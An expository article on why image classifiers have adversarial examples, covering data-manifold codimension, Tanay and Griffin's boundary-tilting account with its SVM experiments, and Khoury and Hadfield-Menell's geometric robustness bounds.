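# Boundary tilting and codimension: why classifiers fail just off the data manifold

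## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and codimension

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. A person looking at the image usually doesn't notice the change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and image classifiers are still vulnerable to it. Researchers first attributed it to rare pockets of misclassified inputs scattered through the input space, or to networks behaving too much like linear functions.

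Boundary tilting and the codimension argument are two linked explanations of adversarial examples. Both start from the observation that natural images occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible images, so a classifier can be right on nearly every natural image and wrong just beside it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the surface where a classifier's output changes can lie close to the data, tilted almost parallel to it, with little or no loss of accuracy. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasized how many directions lead off the data, any of which could be used for an attack.

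### Classifiers and attacks

A classifier here is a function that takes d numbers, returns a score for each of several classes, and picks the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset with ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, consists of colour images 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and every image is a point in a space with 3,072 axes. The number of axes, d, is called the ambient dimension. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where two classes tie for the highest score. An image's distance to the boundary is the length of the smallest change that alters its predicted label, and in ordinary networks this distance is tiny for almost every image. Tanay and Griffin call this a paradox because the classes seem to be well separated and yet to meet everywhere.

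Most papers measure the size of a change by its L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. With intensities running from 0 to 1, the usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞ (eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255). These limits allow quite different changes. Shifting every coordinate by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well over the L2 limit, while an attacker held to the L2 limit could change a single coordinate by half its range. Neither norm matches human vision very well. Tanay and Griffin point out that a change in one corner pixel has the same L∞ size as the same change across the whole image.

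Attackers find adversarial examples with the gradient, the list of slopes showing how fast the classifier's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) rises as each input coordinate increases. The loss rises most steeply along the gradient under an L2 limit, while under an L∞ limit the steepest move changes every coordinate by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its slope. Because the slopes change as the input changes, the standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes small steps. It starts from a random point within the limit, computes the gradient, and moves each coordinate by, say, 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls any coordinate that is more than 8/255 from its original value back to that limit, and repeats.

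Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop, so that the network learns from images perturbed to fool its current weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as one problem nested in another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

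Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. With ten attack steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

Researchers measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a stated perturbation limit. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack could only lower the figure. The paper's example of an ordinary network, a WideResNet-28-10, classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust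 accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 limit.

Adversarial training makes classifiers much more robust, but a large gap remains between their accuracy on attacked images and on clean ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an attack limit of 8/255 reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. On average, the robust models at that limit are about 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. A perfect score under attack is probably the wrong target. In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the images attacked at this limit no longer fit their original label even to people, so a sensible ceiling is nearer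 90%.

### The data manifold

*GradID* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, illustrates the geometry with a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. Locating a point on the sheet takes three coordinates in the room but only two on the paper. The sheet is a manifold, a shape that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension k when one zooms in far enough. Its intrinsic dimension k is 2, and the ambient dimension d, that of the room, is 3. At any point, two independent directions run along the paper (the tangent directions) and one is perpendicular to it (the normal direction). The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent normal directions. It is 1 for the sheet and 2 for a thread in the same room.

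Any small displacement of a data point splits in exactly one way into a part tangent to the data manifold and a part normal to it. A perturbation is called on-manifold if it keeps the point on the manifold and off-manifold if it moves the point off.

The manifold hypothesis says that images, like the sheet of paper in a room, lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two standard reasons for believing this. Small changes in brightness, contrast and the like turn any photograph into a similar one, and random pixels almost never make a picture. They also call the hypothesis controversial, and nobody can measure the surface's dimension, k, directly from an image.

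A common way to estimate the data manifold's dimension uses the distances from each data point to its two nearest neighbours. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so the second-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than the nearest. If the data fill k dimensions evenly at small scales, the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances averages 1/k. The second neighbour is then typically about 65% further away than the first on a sheet of paper (k = 2), but only about 5% further away when k = 20. Salvatore and colleagues used this method to estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class lie on a manifold of about 20 dimensions. On that estimate, an image has 20 tangent directions and 3,052 normal ones.

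The estimate of 20 for CIFAR-10 is uncertain, and the true k may be several times larger. Pope and colleagues tested a related neighbour-based estimator on synthetic dog pictures from an image generator, with all but ten of the generator's inputs held fixed, and got roughly ten, which is encouraging. For CIFAR-10 as a whole they report 13 to 26, depending on how many neighbours they use. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports about 16 to 34 for the bird and cat classes. Neighbour methods tend to underestimate when the sample is small for the dimension, and estimators built on diffusion models (a type of image generator) give far higher values: for handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues cite 66 to 152 per digit, against 13 or 14 from a neighbour method. A larger k would barely change the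 codimension of CIFAR-10, since even k = 150 would leave 2,922 normal directions. For ImageNet photographs at the usual resolution, d is 150,528 and Pope and colleagues estimate k at 26 to 43.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define robustness geometrically. They model each class as its own manifold, surrounded by a tube containing all points within a distance ε of the manifold. A classifier is robust at size ε if it classifies every point in the tube correctly. The tube extends in all d dimensions, however small ε is, while the training and test data extend in only k. Adversarial training covers more than the data but less than the whole tube, since it aims to make the network correct on a ball of radius ε around each training point.

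### What the labels leave open

Suppose a function f gives the right answer everywhere on the data manifold, and let g be any function that is zero on the manifold and takes arbitrary values elsewhere. Then f + g agrees with f on every natural image. The two functions have the same training and test error, and no number of correctly labelled natural images would be enough to distinguish them. Because g is zero everywhere on the manifold, its slope is zero in every tangent direction, but its slopes in the normal directions can take any value.

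*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a careful version of this for curved manifolds. Any smooth function on the manifold extends to a smooth function on the whole space, and the extension's normal derivatives can be chosen freely, subject to a technical condition. The paper studies methods, often based on gradients, for explaining a classifier's decisions, but the theorem applies equally to attacks.

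When the data lie in a flat subspace the construction fits on one line. Let n be a unit vector normal to the data, so that n·x = b for every data point x, and let w·x + c be the score of a linear two-class classifier, with the sign of the score giving the class and with w having no component along n. Now use this score instead:

w·x + c + λ(n·x − b)

The added term is zero at every data point for any λ. But the distance from a data point to the boundary is now |w·x + c| / √(‖w‖² + λ²), which approaches zero as λ grows. Anders and colleagues give an example from lending. A bank scores applicants on gender and income, then adds the tax they paid as a third input, which is always 0.4 times income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score doesn't change any real applicant's score. But an error of 0.001 in the tax entry now shifts the score by 1, which would have taken a change of 10 in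 income in the original model.

None of this alone makes a classifier vulnerable. A classifier with λ = 0 fits the labels exactly as well as one with λ = 1,000, but it ignores the normal direction, so an attacker gains nothing by moving in that direction. High codimension means that there are many such λs, 3,052 in the CIFAR-10 example, but does not determine their sizes. It does allow small slopes to add up. If training left a small slope s in each of the 3,052 normal directions, the slopes would combine into a gradient of length s × √3,052, about 55 times s. Those slopes would have to come from the learning method, whether from the starting weights, the penalty on large weights, the form of the network, or the way training stops.

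Good test accuracy does not rule out adversarial examples. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) constructs a classification problem on which an ordinarily trained two-layer network can reach 100% test accuracy while its gradients are normal to the manifold for half of the inputs. Because the problem was built for this purpose, it proves that this can happen but is not evidence of how often it does. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) shows that robustness to off-manifold perturbations is equivalent to having gradients that lie along the manifold. For small perturbations, the relevant questions are therefore how large the normal component of the gradient is and what determines its size.

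Researchers have proposed different causes for failures off the manifold. Tanay and Griffin blame weak regularisation, meaning too small a penalty on complicated solutions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell blame training that makes the classifier robust only within small balls around the samples. Later authors have looked at what remains of a network's random starting weights. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold itself, and missing information about directions normal to it cannot explain those.

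### Random noise and aimed perturbations

Random noise moves an image almost straight off the data manifold, because few of the available directions are tangent to it. For a random perturbation δ with no preferred direction, we can choose d perpendicular axes so that the first k are tangent to the manifold and the rest are normal to it. The squared components of δ add up to its squared length, and by symmetry each axis accounts for an equal share on average, so the tangent directions together account for k/d. For k = 20 and d = 3,072 that is 0.65%, and even for k = 150 it is under 5%.

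Adversarial perturbations may not do the same, because an attacker follows the gradient, and the gradient must have some tangent part for the classifier to separate natural images by label. The 0.65% is a useful baseline for a perturbation chosen without regard to the manifold.

The other calculation concerns a single fixed direction. The squared component of a random δ along it averages 1/d of δ's squared length, so the typical component is 1/√d of its length, or 0.018 when d = 3,072. If the classifier is locally linear, a perturbation changes the score by w·δ. Random noise then typically changes the score by about 0.018 times as much as a perturbation of the same length along w, and half the time in the wrong direction. To have the same effect, the noise must be about √3,072, or 55, times as long, although a single draw can need a good deal more or less.

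An image can lie very close to the decision boundary and still keep its label under ordinary noise. If the boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.1, an aimed perturbation can cross it with a typical change of 0.0018 per coordinate, less than half of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Random noise would need a typical change of 0.1 per coordinate, or around 25 steps, which would be visible as grain.

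The √d gap for linear classifiers already appears in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). They proved that the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's output within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. If m is 1% of d, it is only about ten times as long. They also proved that the same holds for nonlinear classifiers whose boundary curves gently enough. On four image networks, with m between d/4 and d/100, the average length they measured was within 10% of the prediction, which suggests that the boundaries of real networks are fairly flat near the data.

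The factor of 55 depends only on d and would be the same if the data filled all 3,072 dimensions. That networks tolerate noise but fail under attack is therefore not evidence for the codimension argument in particular. The subspace version is more relevant. With m = 20, an attacker confined to the tangent directions would need a perturbation about 12 times as long as the best unrestricted one, while an attacker confined to the 3,052 normal directions would need one less than 1% longer. Both figures assume that the gradient is oriented at random with respect to the manifold. This assumption does not hold in a trained network, where how much of the gradient points off the manifold depends on the data and the training method.

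## Linear classifiers and boundary tilting

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so a single vector of weights determines how it responds to changes off the data manifold. Tanay and Griffin worked out boundary tilting for this simple case, arguing against the two earlier explanations, pockets and linearity.

### Pockets and linearity

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described adversarial examples as pockets of very low probability in the input space and compared them to the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin turned this comparison into a classifier for the sign of a number, which labels positive irrationals and negative rationals "plus" and all other numbers "minus". It classifies almost every randomly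 drawn number correctly, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each one.

They object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the high nonlinearity of deep networks, but linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. The pockets also don't show up in experiments. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved an image further and further in an adversarial direction and found that the wrong label persisted over a wide, unbroken range of distances.

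Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linearity explanation instead. Suppose that a classifier's score is w·x, and that an attacker changes every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size m, the score changes by

ε × m × d

The change per pixel stays at ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, d, so in a large enough image many invisible changes add up to a big change in the score. Their main example uses MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, so d = 784. A logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under an attack with ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks should be vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. A single step along the sign of the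 gradient did fool the deep networks they tried.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) uses this argument to predict that every linear classifier has adversarial examples and that the problem gets worse as d grows. Tanay and Griffin had already produced evidence against both predictions.

On the second prediction, they pointed out that the score w·x also grows with d. If the pixels and weights of a larger image have the same distribution as before, w·x and the attacker's change to it, εmd, grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied d by 51, added slight noise to both the original and enlarged images, and trained a linear classifier on each set. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of the test digits rose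 from 4.6 to 31 with the larger images, but the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the altered digits looked much the same.

This works because the new pixels carry as much information about the digit as the old ones did. If they carried none and the classifier still gave them weight, the attacker's effect would grow with d but the gap between the classes would not. I read the experiment as showing that dimension is harmless when the classifier's weights follow the differences between the classes, but not whether they do follow them.

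To test the first prediction, Tanay and Griffin built a problem with d = 10,000 on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half almost no weight and weighted the right half evenly. To change the label of an image from the black class, an attacker has to raise the 5,000 pixels in its right half to mid-grey, an L2 change of about 35. A person would also see the resulting image as halfway between the classes.

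They also doubted that the MNIST attack was the same phenomenon as attacks on deep networks. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the perturbations that fool a large image network are invisible at normal strength and look like fine-grained noise when magnified.

A later experiment tested the linearity of trained networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and they are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial example lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. This rules out the strictest version of the linearity explanation but not a looser one, because a network can still be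 nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions if its slope changes little at each crossing.

### Vulnerability as an angle

Tanay and Griffin measure the vulnerability of a linear classifier by reflecting images in its decision boundary. Let w now be a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, and w₀ an offset. The score

s(x) = w·x + w₀

is then the distance from the image x to the boundary, negative on the side of class I and positive on the side of class J. The nearest point on the boundary is x − s(x)w. Going the same distance again gives the mirror image:

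m(x) = x − 2s(x)w

The classifier puts the mirror image in the other class with the same confidence it had in the original. By the paper's definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if the mirror images of class I are exactly the images of class J, and vice versa. The black-and-white problem meets this condition because reflection turns a black right half white and leaves the noise unchanged. Real classes of images are unlikely to meet it exactly, so it is more useful to measure how closely they do.

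The measure compares a classifier with the nearest centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average is closer. The nearest centroid classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the two averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. It is the only linear boundary that reflects one class average onto the other. So if any linear classifier has no adversarial examples on a given problem, it is this one, and Tanay and Griffin treat it as the least vulnerable even when it has some.

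Now take a boundary that also passes through the midpoint between the averages, but whose perpendicular w makes an angle δ with the line joining them. Call the distance between the averages D. The average of class I is (D/2) cos δ from the boundary, so its mirror image is D cos δ away from it. The two averages and this mirror image form a right-angled triangle with D as its longest side, which means that the mirror image misses the average of class J by D sin δ. Adversarial strength is the arctangent of the miss divided by the distance moved:

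strength = arctan(D sin δ / D cos δ) = δ

Tanay and Griffin call δ the deviation angle. At 0°, reversing the classifier's output on the average 3 requires turning it into the average 7. Near 90°, the average 3 is almost identical to its mirror image across the boundary. If the boundary is closer to one class's average, that class has the stronger adversarial examples.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) adds a formula that holds regardless of the boundary's position. If the two classes have equally many training images and distances for misclassified images count as negative, the average distance from a training image to the boundary is (D/2) cos δ. The data determine D, so for a given dataset this average depends only on the angle δ.

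### Tilting the boundary

A large deviation angle would not matter much if it always ruined the classifier's accuracy. Tilting is a way of increasing the angle while keeping the accuracy. Choose a direction z along which the images barely vary, and split w into a part along z and a part along a perpendicular unit vector v:

w = cos α · v + sin α · z

Tilting the boundary means increasing the angle from α to β while adjusting the offset so that the boundary pivots where it cuts through the data.

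If the images do not vary along z, this is the earlier construction with the extra term λ(n·x − b), expressed as an angle. Every image then keeps its label, and its distance to the boundary shrinks by the factor cos β / cos α.

If the images vary slightly along z, some labels do change. Tanay and Griffin calculate how many for a cloud of data with a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance V₁ along v and V₂ along z. The calculation is easiest for a round cloud, where V₁ = V₂. Two lines through its centre at an angle θ disagree about two opposite wedges, which hold a share θ/π of the points. Any other normal cloud becomes round if one rescales its axes, and the rescaling multiplies the tangent of each tilt angle by r = √(V₂/V₁). The share of labels that change is therefore

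(1/π) × [arctan(r tan β) − arctan(r tan α)]

In their example, V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 10⁻⁶, so r = 0.001, and the boundary tilts from 9° to 81°. The tangents are 0.158 and 6.31, so the bracket is about 0.00615, and dividing by π gives 0.00196. About 0.2% of the labels change. Since cos 81° / cos 9° is 0.158, the boundary is now 6.3 times closer to a typical image. Tilting it further, to 89°, would bring it about 57 times closer than it was at 9° and change 1.8% of the labels. Some of those changes could correct mistakes, so the error rate rises by at most that much. Tilting would usually change fewer labels if the two classes had a gap between them, because in this example the cloud is densest right at the boundary.

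Tilting along z increases the deviation angle δ whenever z is perpendicular to the line joining the class averages. If φ is the angle between v and that line, then cos δ = cos β cos φ, and δ approaches 90° as β does. So if the data have a direction of low enough variance, then for any linear classifier there is another that is almost exactly as accurate and has arbitrarily strong adversarial examples.

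Boundary tilting can occur with only one such direction, unlike the effect described by the codimension argument. In *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, Tanay (2018) says that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, and illustrates this with a tilted boundary in two dimensions and an untilted one in 785. But dimension helps explain why a classifier would tilt. Tanay notes that a linear classifier with many nearly flat directions available can often separate its training images perfectly, even if no linear boundary separates the underlying classes.

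Some tilt is useful because the nearest centroid classifier is seldom the most accurate. Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples into three types on this basis. Type 0 examples affect the nearest centroid classifier itself. Types 1 and 2 affect tilted classifiers, and the threshold between them is the smallest deviation angle at which a linear classifier reaches the lowest error rate possible for any linear classifier on the problem. Up to that angle, adversarial examples are type 1, and better accuracy can compensate for them. Beyond it, they are type 2, and there is no compensating gain in accuracy, since a less tilted classifier would be at least as accurate.

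### Experiments with support vector machines

Tanay and Griffin tested whether an ordinary training method would tilt a boundary too far. They used support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to find the boundary with the widest margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest training images. A hard-margin machine must put every training image on the correct side of the boundary. A soft-margin machine can leave some on the wrong side, but training adds a penalty for each, scaled by a parameter C. A low C means strong regularisation.

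They returned to the black-and-white problem and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. No classifier can be expected to label more than half of the noise images correctly, so the lowest achievable error rate is 2.5%. The soft-margin machine had a training error of 2.2%, slightly below that limit, and a deviation angle of 2.9°. The hard-margin machine had zero training error and a deviation angle of 87°. By the formula for average distance, its boundary was about 20 times closer to the images than the soft-margin machine's. The perturbations that fooled the hard-margin machine were faint and noise-like, much like those that fool deep networks, even though it was a linear classifier. The soft-margin machine had no such problem on the same data.

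The hard-margin machine had to separate the noise images labelled "black" from those labelled "white". With 10,000 pixels, some direction separated them by chance, but it did not help classify new images. Because the machine maximised the smallest distance to the boundary, the average distance fell sharply.

The same result appeared more gradually with MNIST 3s and 7s. Across seven values of C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10, the deviation angle rose from about 4° to about 83°, almost in proportion to the logarithm of C. Test error was lowest at C = 10⁻². At the three highest values of C, training error approached zero and test error rose again, the usual sign of overfitting. Tanay and Griffin classify the adversarial examples at those three settings as type 2.

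Tanay and Griffin later explained why regularisation controls the angle. Let L be the length of the weight vector before it is scaled to length 1. The machine's loss on an image is max(0, 1 − L × distance), where the distance is negative for a misclassified image. If strong regularisation keeps L small, every image contributes to the loss, and the average loss is 1 − L(D/2) cos δ, which is smallest at δ = 0, the angle of the nearest centroid classifier. If L is large, almost all the loss comes from misclassified images, so training tilts the boundary as far as needed to classify them correctly.

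### Low variance and zero variance

In their 2016 experiments, Tanay and Griffin also measured which directions the boundary tilted along. They took the 783 directions perpendicular to the line between the class averages, sorted them by how much the training images vary along them, and divided them into 27 groups of 29. At moderate regularisation, most of the tilt was along high-variance directions. At the best setting, C = 10⁻², the weight in each group closely followed the spread of the data along that group's directions. At the three overfitted settings, low-variance directions began to dominate.

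But the weights never tilted into the last five groups, a total of 145 directions along which the images do not vary at all. If all the training images have the same value along a direction, that direction cannot help to separate them, so a classifier cannot use it to overfit. A support vector machine's weight vector has a component of exactly zero along any such direction, because the vector is a sum of training images multiplied by coefficients that add up to zero.

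If data lie in a perfectly flat subspace, a support vector machine sets the λ of every normal direction to zero, so high codimension alone does not help an attacker. The vulnerability in these experiments came from directions in which the data vary slightly, which can count as tangent or normal depending on how thick one takes the manifold to be. Neural networks, however, keep weight in directions of exactly zero variance because their starting weights are random, as later work on two-layer networks showed.

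Rescaling the pixels changes which directions a classifier can use with little regularisation penalty. Tanay and Griffin tried two standard methods: pixelwise normalisation, which divides each pixel by its own spread, and whitening, which does the same for each principal component (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data varies along them). For each method, they chose the C that performed best. Test error was 1.2% with normalisation and 1.5% with whitening, slightly better than without either. Yet the deviation angles, measured in the original pixel space, were about 86° and 90°. After whitening, an L2 change of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to produce an adversarial example, and random changes could also alter the label.

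The penalty on large weights explains this. Dividing the data along a direction by its tiny spread stretches it, so a modest weight on the stretched data is equivalent to an enormous weight on the original pixels, but the penalty applies only to the modest weight. With whitening, the directions that came to dominate should have had no variance, but rounding errors gave them a small amount.

These two classifiers fit poorly with the view that overfitting causes the tilt. C was chosen for performance and they had good test accuracy, yet they were more vulnerable than any of the overfitted machines trained on raw pixels. They were vulnerable because the penalty controlled a different distance from the one an attacker has to cover. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that this kind of regularisation helps only when it acts directly on pixels, which is a serious limitation for deep networks, where most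 weights act on features several layers removed from the pixels.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Tanay and Griffin guessed that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, and come from overfitting through some nonlinear equivalent of tilting. Their evidence was that in both cases the perturbations are faint and look like noise. Two years later, Tanay conceded that the picture of a single tilted plane does not apply to modern networks, because their boundaries are too convoluted.

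Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that something like tilting can occur inside a network. They edited the first layer of a trained network that reads house numbers so that it responded strongly to a few dozen low-variance directions. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the typical perturbation needed to fool the network became about 20 times smaller. They also got a standard convolutional network to learn such a weakness from data, by adding a faint low-variance pattern to as few as 0.1% of its training images and giving those images a fixed label. Networks can therefore be very sensitive to directions in which natural images barely vary, and will learn to use those directions if they help predict the labels. The researchers created the weakness deliberately in both experiments, so it remains unclear how much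 of it ordinary training creates.

If overfitting were the cause, stronger regularisation should help, and for linear classifiers, weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) does help. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on all ten MNIST digits with increasing weight decay, and the average change per pixel needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14. Test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%, so in the taxonomy's terms this looks more like type 1 than type 2. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated the attack on 3s and 7s that had produced 99% errors. Starting from the average 3 minus the average 7 and training with weight decay, they reduced the error under attack to 59%, while the error on clean digits rose from 1.6% to 4%.

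Results for networks are weaker. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weak and with strong weight decay. The network with strong decay had a lower test error (1.2% against 1.6%) and took larger, more meaningful perturbations to fool, as one would expect if the adversarial examples of the one with weak decay were type 2. But they showed these perturbations for only ten example digits, and they reported that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a related penalty on a different MNIST network and found no useful setting, because the penalty either stopped the network from fitting the training data or gave no benefit. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues found that weight decay usually raised a four-layer network's accuracy under attack by 3 to 6 percentage points, but the gain disappeared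 at perturbations above 16/255. They still maintained that most adversarial examples seen in practice are type 2.

Adversarial training helps networks far more than weight decay does. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it works by removing tilt along low-variance directions. Experiments on image classifiers test this idea more directly.

Calling a deep network's adversarial examples type 2 also implies that some other classifier is at least as accurate and less vulnerable, but nobody has trained one for CIFAR-10. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison is less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier. Tanay and colleagues reply that people reliably tell birds from bicycles, so accuracy and robustness can't fundamentally conflict on natural images. That is a good reason to think a better classifier exists, but it doesn't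 show whether reducing overfitting is the way to get one.

### Later tests of the overfitting claim

Researchers have since tested overfitting more directly by putting wrong labels in the training data. A network that fits those labels has overfitted by construction, but it often still does well on clean test images, which is called benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that as the share of wrong labels grows, the error under attack jumps while the ordinary test error rises much more slowly. Networks take longer to fit the wrong labels than the right ones, so stopping training early avoids some of the damage. These results agree well with the hard-margin experiment, where fitting a few unlearnable images brought the boundary close to all the others.

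*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a theorem linking fitted label noise to adversarial vulnerability, and adds that the learning method's inductive bias can make the effect much stronger. Its experiments suggest that human labelling errors do less harm than the same number of random ones. Experiments with random labels may therefore overstate how much overfitting contributes to the vulnerability of networks trained on real datasets.

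Overfitting does not always make a classifier vulnerable. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that a linear classifier can fit noisy labels during adversarial training and still come close to the lowest possible error under attack, as long as the perturbations are moderate. Their result is for a particular model of the data, but it separates fitting noise from tilting towards the data, which the 2016 experiments did not.

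The oldest objection to blaming overfitting, and probably still the hardest to answer, is that different models share adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one network often fool another trained on entirely different images, and concluded that overfitting to a particular training set could not be the whole explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues found that models also tend to agree on the wrong answer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. In the hard-margin experiment, the direction of the tilt depended on which noise images happened to be in the training set, so tilting caused by fitted noise gives no obvious reason for networks to share their mistakes. Tilting towards faint patterns that do predict the label would give a reason, but it would not be overfitting.

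Ten years later, the link between adversarial directions and overfitting is still untested at scale. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) presents evidence from several architectures and datasets that boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, but leaves the link to overfitting for future work.

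## Circles and planes embedded in higher dimensions

Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines put no weight on directions along which the training images never varied, so adding more of those directions would have made no difference. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested whether neural networks behave the same way. They embedded two circles and two flat squares, shapes whose geometry they knew exactly, in spaces with more and more dimensions, so that only the codimension changed. They also worked out how densely the training points must cover the data manifold to make a classifier robust, comparing adversarial training with the nearest neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point.

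### The decision axis

Suppose that each class lies on its own manifold and that the manifolds do not touch. Almost every point in the input space is closest to a single class, so a ball growing around it touches that class first. The decision axis is the set of remaining points, whose nearest data belong to two or more classes at once. For two parallel planes, it is the plane halfway between them. For concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, it is the circle of radius 2, which becomes a cylinder when the space has a third dimension.

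As a decision boundary, the decision axis stays as far from every class as possible. A hard-margin support vector machine also maximizes this distance, but only among flat boundaries. The shortest distance from the data to the decision axis is the reach, R. R is 1 for the two circles and for two planes that are 2 apart. For any ε below R, the tubes of radius ε around the classes do not overlap, and the decision axis classifies every point in them correctly. So a robust classifier exists, and the problem is to learn one from samples.

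For a circle in 501 dimensions, a point in the tube has one coordinate along the circle and 500 away from it. The training data include labels only for points where all 500 are zero.

The decision axis also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that for two concentric spheres, the smallest L2 distance between the inner sphere and the best boundary under an L∞ limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For radii of 1 and 3 and d = 3,072, their formula puts this boundary about 0.05 from the inner sphere at its closest, compared with 1 for the best L2 boundary. In general, no single boundary is best for both norms, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree with researchers who blamed overfitting when an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks did badly under L2 attacks.

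### How much of the tube adversarial training covers

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bounded the share of the tube that lies inside adversarial training's balls of radius ε around the training points. Write V_m for the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius ε, N for the number of training points and vol(M) for the k-dimensional volume of the data manifold. Then

share ≤ (N × V_d) / (V_(d−k) × vol(M))

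The numerator is the total volume of the balls if none of them overlap. The denominator is a lower bound on the volume of the tube, found by attaching a (d − k)-dimensional ball of normal displacements to every point of the manifold. This requires ε to be small enough that the tube doesn't intersect itself. For a fixed number of training points, the bound shrinks roughly as (2π/(d − k))^(k/2), which goes to zero as the codimension grows.

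For example, if training points lie on a flat plane (k = 2) in a square grid with spacing √2 × ε, every point of the plane is within ε of at least one of them. The balls then cover the plane but fill at most π/d of the tube, which is 3.1% at d = 100 and 0.1% at d = 3,072. With k = 20, the value estimated for CIFAR-10 classes, the same calculation at d = 3,072 gives a bound of about 10⁻²⁰.

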